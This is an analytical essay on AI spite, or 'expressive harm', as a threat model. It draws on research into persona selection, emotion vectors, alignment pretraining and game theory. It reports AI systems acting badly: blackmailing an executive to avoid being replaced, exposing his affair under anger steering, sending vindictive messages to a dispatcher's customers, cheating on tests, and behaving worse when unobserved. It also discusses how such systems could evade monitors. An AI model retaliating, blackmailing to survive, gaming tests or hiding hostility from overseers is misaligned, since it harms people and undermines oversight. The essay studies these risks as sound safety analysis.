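Mowshowitz also argues that power is useful for any goal that doesn't directly conflict with having it. A system that wanted to hurt people could hurt more of them if it had more money and computers and nobody could switch it off. If that argument is right, safeguards against power-seeking should catch such a system, whatever it wanted the power for.

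Thorstad separates three easily confused claims. Power may make a goal easier to reach, an agent may pursue power, and it may pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each is harder to establish than the one before. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to instrumental convergence, but finds only "a non-trivial grain of truth" in it and leaves open how seeking power relates to disempowering others.

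How much power a spiteful system would seek probably depends on the size of its grudge. The furniture company's agent already had an email account and a list of customers, so more computing power would have added little, and trying to get it might have alerted the company. In a footnote about human attackers, Amodei explains that seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, but people with little power can do great damage wherever attack is much easier than defence.

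Thorstad's other values stop him from robbing banks, but a system that hated humanity in general might count our loss of control as a benefit. It would also have to survive and keep its access for as long as it wanted to keep hurting people. The power-seeking argument therefore covers malice on that scale, and safeguards against power-seeking are a sensible first defence. The argument doesn't cover harm that a system can do with the permissions it already has.

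### A capable system would drop costly outbursts

Mowshowitz agrees that current models are best treated as psychologically complex, but he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over it" and act optimally. He sees the complexity as a way of coping with limitations, so it should disappear as the limitations do. For example, losing your temper with a haulier makes it harder to hire lorries, so a more capable agent wouldn't do it.

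This is plausible for outbursts that cost a system something it wants. It doesn't work for a system that wants the harm itself, because better planning helps an agent pursue its goals but doesn't change them. Bostrom's reasoning about goal-content integrity implies that a capable agent would normally try to keep its spite, and greater intelligence would make it better at revenge. Bostrom allows exceptions. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with it, which may give it a reason to change those goals. A spiteful system might get rid of its spite to win trust, but only if its partners could tell that it had done so.

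Amodei's discussion of human killers gives the reply some support. He suggests that ability and destructive motive may be negatively correlated in people. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a stable personality and a promising career, and would need "pure malice, intense grievance, or instability" to go through with it. There are exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. However, capable people are restrained partly by how much they have to lose, and a copy of a language model has no career to lose.

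There is also some experimental evidence on whether models become more consistent as they improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally ran each question at least 30 times and divided the models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. It runs from 0 for a model that always fails in the same way to 1 for a model whose failures follow no pattern.

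Suppose a model receives the same insult 100 times and gives three cruel answers. If a cruel answer scores 1 and a civil one scores 0, the average squared error is 0.03. Of that, 0.0009 is squared bias and 0.0291 is variance, so variance makes up 97 percent of the error. A model with a lasting grudge that gave 100 cruel answers would have no variance, and all of its error would be bias.

In the experiments, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on both science questions and programming tasks. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as inconsistent as smaller models or slightly worse. Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the variance, but averaging can't undo a cruel email that an agent has already sent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem,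 and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These results count against the idea that models simply grow out of erratic behaviour, and against lasting spite, which would show up as bias. They measure inconsistency in general, so they can't show that any of it resembles anger. The models were from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and Amodei says that coherence over long tasks increases as models become more capable. Mowshowitz may therefore be right about some future system's outbursts. People would still be at risk from the less capable models that companies use in the meantime, and from a system whose goal is to hurt someone.

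### Indifference is the likelier route to catastrophe

Someone could accept that expressive harm is possible and still think it a distraction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the familiar point that AI can be dangerous without malevolence. It adds that researchers don't need to decide whether a system has any reason to dislike people before investigating whether people would keep effective control of it.

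*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* goes further and predicts "callous indifference" from artificial superintelligence (ASI) unless researchers find a way to prevent it. The argument is about reinforcement learning and planning algorithms, which search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. Such an algorithm can turn the harmless idea that a person's happiness is good into a drive to maximise the probability that the person is happy, which it could do by drugging them.

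But this prediction is about a particular kind of system. The same essay accepts that an AI that learns by imitating people isn't ruthless by default, because the people it imitates aren't. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, think language models have roughly human goals for this reason, and that the classic arguments don't apply well to them. This doesn't entirely reassure them, since people still start wars. They also warn that training a model to reason towards answers a computer can check may make it more like the systems the classic arguments describe.

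Developers now use both pretraining and reinforcement learning on the same model, and the combination could be worse than either alone. Pretraining might leave a model with a desire for revenge, and reinforcement learning might then make it ruthless about whatever it already wants. It would pursue a person's suffering as ruthlessly as it would pursue a person's happiness. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat malice and indifference as mutually exclusive forecasts.

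*Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a different explanation of hostile behaviour. It lists cases in which chatbots threatened users, and one in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and treats them as signs of alien drives that happen to overlap with helpfulness most of the time. A model that plays a sea captain doesn't become one, so a model that plays a villain may not be malicious underneath. This may well be true, but an alien drive could still be aimed at a person's distress, and even a performance counts as expressive harm if it injures someone.

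The same page describes chatbots that feed users' delusions even though they say, when asked, that doing so is wrong. This weakens the case for optimism based on models' answers to moral questions. For example, when Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. Such an answer shows that a model understands why cruelty is wrong, but it doesn't show how the model would treat someone who had just insulted it.

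The reply from indifference succeeds against the claim that malice, rather than indifference, is the main explanation of how AI could cause human extinction. But it is a poor reason to leave malice out of a threat model altogether. Malice could be fairly common even if it isn't necessary for extinction, and most organisations that use AI have to plan for much smaller harms.

### What the two models predict

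Expressive harm deserves its own entry in a threat model if it leads people to expect different things. On several points it does.

| | Power-seeking | Expressive harm |
|---|---|---|
| When harm appears | When it helps, for example just before a replacement | After a provocation, or in a situation that resembles a hostile scene in human writing; it may continue after the goal is met |
| Likely target | Whoever has what the system needs or stands in its way | Whoever gave offence, or members of a disliked group |
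| Incentives and concessions | Should work if they are large enough and the system believes them | Work less well, and may have no effect on an outburst |
| Concealment | The system hides what people would stop, and reveals threats that have to be seen to work | An outburst may be open, but a patient system with a grudge has reason to hide |
| What to monitor | Attempts to gain access, money or copies of itself, or to weaken oversight | How the system treats particular people, especially after an insult or once its task is finished |

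Getting the difference over incentives wrong could have serious consequences. Salib and Goldstein see people and AI systems as competitors for scarce resources, each choosing to cooperate or fight based on what it expects the other to do. They propose giving capable systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring some kinds of lawsuit, so that cooperation becomes the better choice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes the more modest proposal that when a system wants something nobody intended it to want, developers should consider providing it if doing so takes little and they haven't caught the system behaving dangerously. Both proposals work best if the system can get what it wants without making anyone worse off.

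A spiteful system may not fit that assumption. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* treats vengefulness as separate from strategic punishment. It also explains why a vengeful agent is harder to bargain with. The agent values the other side's losses, so it minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and winning is worth more to it.

A spiteful system demands larger concessions. Suppose a system and a company can divide 10 units by agreement, while a fight would leave the system with 4 and the company with nothing. A system that cares only about its own share will accept any offer above 4. If it values an outcome at its own share minus a quarter of the company's, it will hold out for more than 5.2, and if it subtracts the company's whole share, for more than 7. As the spite grows, the share it demands approaches all 10. Concessions may still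 prevent a fight with a mildly spiteful system, but a company that assumes the system is merely self-interested will offer too little.

Concealment is less useful for telling a power-seeking system from a vengeful one. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. In a separate experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it behaved worse. We would expect good behaviour under observation both from a system waiting to seize power and from one waiting to take revenge. An open outburst is more informative, because a power-seeking system has little reason to display hostility that gains it nothing.

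If the furniture company's monitoring software had looked only for new accounts, unexplained spending and altered logs, it would have missed all six messages. To catch them, it would have had to compare each message with the agent's task and detect that the agent was writing about a man it had no further business with. Amodei also mentions that if models do run on personas, researchers should be able to find something like psychological traits inside them, and a developer could then check for vindictiveness before deploying the agent.

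## Tracing harm to imitation of human aggression

An agent can be vindictive only if training made it so, and the most likely source is the text it learned from. That text includes novels and court reports about people who felt insulted and retaliated by complaining to the other person's employer or spreading rumours about their drinking. If the furniture company's agent was imitating such people when it wrote to the dispatcher's customers, it could have learned cruelty without being rewarded for it.

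The argument for imitation has three steps:

1. To predict human writing well, a network has to model how provoked people behave.
2. Post-training makes an assistant mainly by selecting and refining a character from those the network has already learned to write.
3. Developers can't specify how this character should react to everything, so the network fills the gaps with what a person would probably do.

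*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses a short story to show why predicting text requires some understanding of psychology. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the version that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before any post-training, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story, the network had to track what each of them wanted and what Linda didn't know.

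A developer can train a model to play a helpful and honest character, but can't prepare it for every insult it might receive. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model, which has to fill these gaps, to a method actor, who has to get inside a character's head to play the part well.

Crime novelists understand revenge but rarely take it. Similarly, a model's skill at writing angry people is weak evidence about how it will behave as an assistant. A threat model needs to address whether the assistant character draws on that skill when someone provokes it.

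### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned this argument into a theory they call the persona selection model. They credit the idea to earlier writers. In their version, a language model is something like an author, and the assistant is one of the author's characters. That character's goals, beliefs and personality explain most of what users see.

The theory also predicts that training the assistant on an answer to a question will make it more like the sort of character who would answer that way. This would explain emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on one narrow bad task, since someone who sneaks security holes into a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways.

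Just describing a character can have a similar effect. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although they had never given it an example of Pangolin doing so.

Some assistants behave as though they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why people crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seem to get worse when it does. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage emotional language. Gemini's panic is a useful precedent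 for expressive harm because it looks like a display that the model learned from people and that gains it nothing.

Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. Some patterns are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and adding one of them to the model's activity gives the assistant the same trait. So the model seems to produce the assistant's traits with the same patterns it uses to represent people in text. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because researchers may find patterns from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones.

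Marks and colleagues' most relevant prediction is that an assistant might sabotage its developer in revenge for mistreatment. People usually think they deserve moral consideration, so a network may portray the assistant as thinking the same about itself. If the assistant also believes that people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work without its consent, the network may portray it as resentful. Marks and colleagues have no example of this, and in their experience Claude Opus 4.6 has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product but no resentment towards Anthropic.

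They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains. The possibilities range from an alien network that uses the assistant as a mask for its own goals to a neutral one that simulates the assistant and has no goals. One of their experiments makes the purely neutral view hard to accept. They wrote a message in which a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that he will flip a coin, then give it a probability problem if the coin lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. When the model had to fill in the result, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, even though this was part of the user's message and not the assistant's. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two results about equal chances across versions of the test.

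The assistant's preferences may leak into everything else the network writes, which would fit the theory. But Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training could create goals that belong to no character. Checking the assistant for vindictiveness might not reveal those goals.

### How children learn to hit back

Psychologists explain human retaliation in a similar way. *When severe violence becomes a script* summarizes Rowell Huesmann's script theory, in which people learn scripts, the sequences that Anderson and Bushman describe, by observation and rehearsal. A similar situation later brings a script to mind, more easily if the person has encountered that script often, recently or vividly. Before acting on the script, the person weighs it against current goals and normative beliefs about what behaviour is acceptable.

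Huesmann and Guerra measured these beliefs by asking children direct questions, such as how often it is okay for a boy to hit a girl who has said something bad to him, an example quoted in *The Role of Goals, Outcome Expectations, and Normative Beliefs*. *Moral Thinking and Empathy in Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Children and Adolescents* reports that fourth and fifth graders who approved more of aggression behaved more aggressively in sixth grade. Huesmann and Guerra thought that such approval could lead a child to see hostility where there was none, think of aggressive scripts and be less likely to reject them.

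In a language model, pretraining would supply the scripts, an insult would be the cue, and post-training would supply something like normative beliefs. This comparison helps answer the objection that models hardly ever take revenge, despite having read about it constantly. Almost none of the millions of people who follow news of a violent crime copy it, and script theory's explanation is that people check a script against their normative beliefs before acting on it. Reading about revenge is therefore not enough to make a model vengeful, and developers can work on strengthening this check as well as on changing the training text.

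The comparison between children and models is weaker in other respects. A child has roughly one set of beliefs, but a model can play many characters, and the beliefs that restrain the polite assistant may not restrain another persona. Children also learn from the consequences of aggression, since hitting back sometimes works. During pretraining, a network learns only how quarrels usually continue and doesn't experience their consequences, so an imitated act of revenge might be only a display.

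### Turning up anger in Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), probably the most direct test of whether learned emotions can drive an assistant's behaviour. The study started with 171 words for emotion concepts, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm". For each emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one-paragraph stories about a character experiencing it, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total.

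The researchers ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, ignoring the opening of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. They then calculated a pattern, or emotion vector, for each concept. For anger:

anger vector = average activity in the angry stories − average activity across all emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common and leaves what is specific to anger. The researchers also removed patterns prominent in emotionally neutral text.

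The vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. When a user claims to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, raising the stated dose to a dangerous level makes the "afraid" vector more active and the "calm" vector less active. When users criticized the model, its activity just before the reply pointed towards calm, so the vectors don't simply mirror the user's emotions. The model inherits these vectors from pretraining, and post-training changes when they become active, much as the persona selection model would predict.

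The next test was much like the case of the engineer. Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and the executive about to replace it with another AI system was hiding an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. In one run, the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail the executive.

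The researchers tested whether the vectors helped cause the blackmail by steering the model, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity and seeing how its behaviour changes. Adding the desperation vector made blackmail more common, and adding the calm vector made it less common. Reducing nervousness also made blackmail more common, as though the model had become less hesitant.

A moderate amount of anger increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the entire company. Anthropic points out that this destroyed the model's leverage.

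Blackmail works only while the victim has a secret to protect. If the model tells everybody about the executive's affair, it loses that leverage and hurts him for no obvious gain. This shows two of the signs of expressive harm, because the damage goes beyond what the goal needed and the model acts despite serious consequences for itself.

This experiment comes close to a controlled shift from instrumental to expressive harm, because only the amount of anger changed while the scenario and the model stayed the same. Criminologists can't make a robber angrier to test whether he stops pursuing the money, so they have to compare different offenders in different situations.

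But steering can't show what the model was trying to do. Strong steering can damage a model's output, so the model may have lost track of its plan without wanting to hurt anyone. An announcement to the whole company isn't gibberish, but it could still be a blunder. It could also be a strategy, because a disgraced executive might lose the power to replace the model. Comparing the result with equally strong steering towards an unrelated emotion would help to distinguish anger from confusion, and the model's reasoning might show whether it expected to benefit.

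Steering also doesn't show how often this would happen naturally. The researchers built the anger vector from stories about angry characters, who do blurt out secrets in stories. Adding the vector shows that the model has learned this connection and that it can affect the assistant's behaviour. It doesn't show that an insult, or the threat of replacement, would ever produce as much anger as the researchers added. In the unsteered run that Anthropic describes, desperation was the emotion that stood out, which fits a model trying to save itself.

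*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions the comparison with human emotion. In people and other animals, an emotion reorganizes attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas Claude's vectors change what it writes without this reorganization. Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude feels anything, but the difference may still affect how long hostility lasts. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, and found no lasting internal state that corresponds to the assistant's mood. However, the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so an old insult can keep influencing it. If a model's grudge depends on the text in front of it, deleting the conversation and any saved notes should end the grudge, which would not work on a person.

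### Whether models return rudeness

Steering creates anger artificially, so it is worth looking at how models respond to ordinary rudeness. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, used five real arguments over parking spaces that someone had filmed and put on YouTube. At each turn, the two linguists gave ChatGPT 4.0 the real argument up to that point and asked for the most plausible response by one speaker to another. They scored each turn for rudeness:

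score = 2 × insulting constructions + rude words + 1 if the turn addresses "you" + scaled word count

"Idiot" on its own gets 3 points before the adjustment for length, two for the construction and one for the word.

ChatGPT's turns scored about half a point lower for rudeness than the real ones, mainly because it used fewer swear words. But it largely matched the rudeness of the turn it was answering, and its rudeness rose by about a point every 15 turns. It eventually wrote a threat to scratch another driver's car. Sarcasm and other implied insults appeared in 27 percent of its turns, compared with 9 percent of the human ones. Where a woman in the real argument said "Excuse me" and politely asked a man to move, ChatGPT had her tell him to get a grip.

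Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a conversation can gradually override a model's moral safeguards. They see no clear solution, because developers want models to behave like people and also to behave well. AlphaGalileo's press release on the study goes further in its headline, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* (2026).

The experiment doesn't support that headline, because ChatGPT was predicting what an angry driver would say next, not responding to insults aimed at it. As the real drivers grew ruder, good predictions had to grow ruder too. The results are good evidence that the model has learned how quarrels escalate, but they don't show that it would return insults when speaking as itself. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen that comes closer to testing this, in which ChatGPT 4.0 answered rude prompts with less engagement than it did polite ones, but without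 clear rudeness. Since Claude also stayed calm when users criticized it, this suggests that post-training usually stops an assistant from returning an insult. Apparent exceptions include the angry blog post that an AI agent published about a programmer who had rejected its code.

### Text about hostile AI

A model that plays an AI assistant may also imitate the AIs described in its training text. When Marks and colleagues began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should hide its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in stories and essays about AI taking over the world.

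Anthropic similarly attributes Claude's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", in a statement quoted by Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The Next Web (2026) calls this perhaps the simplest explanation, since the test resembled stories about evil AI and Claude acted like the machines in them. But this is Anthropic's belief about the cause, and testing it would require training models on different text.

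*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compares four small models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then described thousands of situations to each model and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. Only some of these situations resembled those in the invented documents.

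| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models behave worse, since removing it helped. Adding more bad examples did little further harm, and none in unfamiliar situations. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which lasted after all the models went through the same post-training. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The good examples lowered average performance on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding them only during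 the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat pretraining from the beginning.

These results apply only indirectly to expressive harm. Tice and colleagues wrote the bad options to be useful to a system with almost any goal, for example by helping it avoid shutdown, so choosing them is not a sign of spite. Much of the fiction that worries AI researchers is also about machines that kill to achieve some further goal. There are exceptions, such as the computer in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, which tortures the last five humans because it hates them. But most of the revenge in a model's training text is human revenge, found in works like *Hamlet* and in posts on divorce forums, and it would remain even if a developer removed every story about hostile robots.

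Removing human revenge from the text as well would be a poor solution, because a model that knew nothing about revenge couldn't recognize it or help its victims. Adding better examples is more promising. Many of Tice and colleagues' good documents show an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it. In Huesmann's terms, these documents teach the check along with the script. A natural next experiment would be to test whether documents about AI systems that put up with insults reduce retaliation, which nobody has yet shown.

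Anthropic has used a related approach on blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that partly used stories about admirable AI systems. Anthropic says that examples of good behaviour were not enough, and that the best methods taught Claude why bad behaviour is wrong. The Next Web reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail on the original test. This result is impressive, but blackmail is an instrumental harm, and it is less clear whether the same training would stop a model that had nothing to gain from hurting someone.

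### Drifting away from the assistant

Post-training may select a good character without holding the model to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models (from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families) play 275 roles, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They recorded the models' internal activity and found that the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average activity for the roles to the average for the default assistant. When they repeated the analysis with personality traits, "calm" and "methodical" were near the assistant's end of the main dimension, and "bitter" and "mercurial" were near the other.

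The researchers used other AI models to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while they helped with code or writing. They drifted away when a user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The drift therefore looks more like a reaction to the latest message than a slow build-up of resentment, although each message also depended on the conversation before it.

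A model that has drifted from the assistant persona isn't necessarily malicious. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from that persona, but a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant persona correlated moderately with harmful answers (between 0.39 and 0.52). Models that stayed close to the persona very rarely gave harmful answers.

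To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which pushes a model's activity back whenever it moves too far from the assistant. If *h* is the activity in one layer of the network, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of the activity along that axis and *τ* is the lowest position allowed, the rule is:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. At position 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds three units of *v* and moves the activity back to 5.

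Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen and Llama with prompts that told them to play characters who would help with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. It also worked in conversations that had gone wrong without such prompts. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened the AI, but it stopped doing so when the researchers replayed the conversation with capping.

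The drift experiment included no quarrels, so it did not test whether insults cause drift or whether capping would prevent retaliation. The models were also much less capable than the best available and did no extended reasoning. A more basic limitation is that an assistant could become hostile without leaving its role. The resentment that Marks and colleagues worry about would belong to the assistant itself, so capping would keep the model in that resentful character.

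### Watching for anger without teaching concealment

Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors during a model's training or use. A spike in the desperation or panic vector could prompt a closer look at the model's output. Because the same vector can be active in many different situations, developers wouldn't need to list every possible kind of misbehaviour in advance. Anthropic hasn't reported a test of how well this would work.

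Another of Anthropic's experiments gives a reason to look inside the model. Claude had to solve programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Adding desperation made it cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone who read only the text would have missed the cause. Anger might be just as hard to see in a polite message to a haulier's customers.

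An alarm for anger would also go off when nothing was wrong. Claude's "angry" vector became active when the model recognized the harm in a user's request for help increasing engagement among young, low-income people who spent heavily. Developers would presumably want to keep that reaction. The vectors also respond to other people's emotions, so the furniture company's alarm might go off when the agent read the dispatcher's insult, whatever the agent did next. It would be more useful to measure anger while the agent was writing and compare it with what it was about to send.

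Anthropic warns that training a model not to use angry language might leave the patterns underlying its anger in place and teach it to mask them, and that this masking could spread to other kinds of deception. Marks and colleagues raise the same concern based on the persona selection model. If a developer trains an assistant to deny having emotions, the network may learn to represent the assistant as having emotions and lying about them, perhaps because someone forced it to. That character might have more reason for resentment than one allowed to complain.

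Nobody has yet shown that this happens with anger. But the programming experiment shows that emotional patterns can drive behaviour without appearing in the text, so polite language is poor evidence that the training worked. Penalizing the anger vector would carry a similar risk, because the model might learn to be hostile in a way the vector doesn't detect, and the developer could then no longer rely on the vector to detect hostility. Activation capping carries less of this risk, because it changes a model's activity only while the model is running and involves no training from which the model could learn concealment.

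## Tracing harm to competition that selects for spite

A system could learn to harm others without a human example to copy. If training rewards an agent for finishing ahead of its rivals, the agent can gain as much by holding a rival back as by improving. An agent that comes to want its rivals to lose may then score higher than one that only wants to do well.

### A formula for spite

Suppose *u*ᵢ is how well an outcome suits agent *i*, and *u*ⱼ is how well it suits another agent, *j*. If agent *i* is spiteful, it values the outcome at

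*u*ᵢ − α*u*ⱼ, with α above 0.

The size of α determines how much of its own payoff the agent will give up to hurt *j*. At α = 0.5, it will give up 1 unit to take more than 2 from *j*. At 0 it is indifferent to *j*'s payoff, and below 0 it prefers *j* to do better.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes three forms of spite, which differ in their targets. With general spite, α is positive towards everyone. With vengeful spite, it is positive only towards those the agent believes have wronged it or broken a rule, and with group-directed spite, only towards members of a particular group. In people, general spite is rare, while the wish to punish wrongdoers is nearly universal and hostility to outsiders has played a large part in genocides. A developer who tests only for general spite could therefore miss the more likely forms. The furniture company's agent did nothing to the haulier who backed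 out politely, so a test with polite strangers would have shown no problem.

A reward can have the same form as the formula. For example, α = 1 when an agent's reward is its own score minus its rival's. But this reward is not enough to identify the agent's motive, because the agent might want only a lead on the scoreboard, or it might want the rival to lose.

### How competition could create it

The Center lists four ways an AI could become spiteful. It could imitate vengeful people, which does not require competition. Spite could also arise because it works as a commitment, because it serves as a proxy for a high score, or because a useful habit of punishment generalizes badly.

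The commitment route works through what opponents believe. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each decides whether to swerve. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version in which each driver gets 6 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

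Suppose one driver has an α of 0.5. If the opponent drives straight on, swerving is worth 2 − 0.5 × 7, or −1.5, and crashing is worth 0, so the spiteful driver prefers to crash. If the opponent swerves, driving on is worth 6 to the spiteful driver and swerving is worth 3, so it never swerves. An opponent without spite who knows this will swerve to get 2 points instead of 0. The spiteful driver then gets 7 points instead of the 6 it would get if both swerved, so training that selected only for points would favour it.

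Two spiteful drivers crash every time they meet, and the advantage disappears if opponents can't tell who is spiteful. The Center cites a 2007 result by Dekel and colleagues that selection doesn't favour such preferences when nobody can observe them. Opponents might recognise spite more easily in a widely used language model than in a stranger, though, because they could have dealt with thousands of its copies.

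Selection can also favor spite when opponents don't know an agent is spiteful. If a developer runs several agents together and keeps the one with the most points, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores instead of raising its own.

The last route is a habit of punishment that outlasts its purpose. The Center cites a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues as evidence that this happens in people. In economic games, people take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. When deciding how severely to punish, they focus more on matching the offence than on preventing another one.

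### When harming a rival pays

Suppose an act costs the agent that does it 1 point and costs one rival 3 points. Training scores each of *N* agents on its own points minus the average of the *N* − 1 others. The act changes the agent's score by

−1 + 3/(*N* − 1)

With two agents, this is a gain of 2 points, so training favours the act. With three, the gain is half a point, and with four it is zero. With five or more, the act lowers the agent's score, so training discourages it.

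The number of competitors matters because only the agent doing the harm sacrifices anything, but all the victim's other competitors benefit too. The formula also assumes that each agent's score is compared with an average. If training instead keeps only the top scorer, hurting the one rival who is close to winning may be worthwhile, however many others are far behind.

Biologists know this formula as a form of William Hamilton's rule, which holds that natural selection favours an act if −*C* + *RB* is above 0, where *C* is the cost to the animal that does it, *B* is the effect on the recipient and *R* is how closely the two are related. Hamilton noticed that if relatedness is measured against the whole population, including the animal itself, the other animals are slightly less related to it than average. In a mixed population of *N* animals, *R* is −1/(*N* − 1). With a cost of 1 and an effect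 of −3, Hamilton's rule gives the expression above.

This led several biologists to predict spite in small populations. Some suggested, for example, that animals hold larger territories than they need to keep others out. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, reject that interpretation. An animal that harms others at random in a small population leaves its own offspring with less competition. They call this harm selfish because, counting that benefit, the animal gains overall. In their model, true spite leaves the animal worse off on balance and can evolve only if the animal can direct the harm at less related victims. In the classic example, described in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, some bacteria release toxins that kill competing strains, and may die in the process.

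The dispute continues. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* models individuals that damage the environment for those who come later, at a cost to themselves and without targeting anyone in particular. In this model, such spite can evolve even in local populations of 50.

Patel and colleagues classify acts by their effect on reproduction, whereas a threat model classifies them by what the agent wants. In the example with two agents, harming the rival is selfish in the biologists' sense because it improves the agent's score, but the agent could still be spiteful in the threat model's sense.

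Economists similarly found that the survival of spite can depend on how strategies are compared. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz, who called the weight in the formula the "degree of spite". In the standard model of evolution in games, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the population's average, and spite dies out. Morgan and Steiglitz instead let a strategy spread if it beat the opponent it had just met, and spite could survive. A tournament that promotes the winner of each match uses much the same rule.

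### Why spite makes agreement harder

Suppose two agents have to split 100 units. If they can't agree, they fight. The fight destroys 40 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects to get 30 units on average by fighting. Without spite, each will accept any share above 30, which leaves a range of acceptable splits 40 units wide.

If both agents have the same α, a fight is worth 30 − 30α to each, and a share of *x* is worth *x* − α(100 − *x*). Setting these equal gives the lowest share that each will accept, (30 + 70α)/(1 + α). The range of splits acceptable to both is then

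40(1 − α)/(1 + α)

| α | Lowest share each accepts | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.5 | about 43 | about 13 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 |

At α = 1, an even split is no better than a fight for either side.

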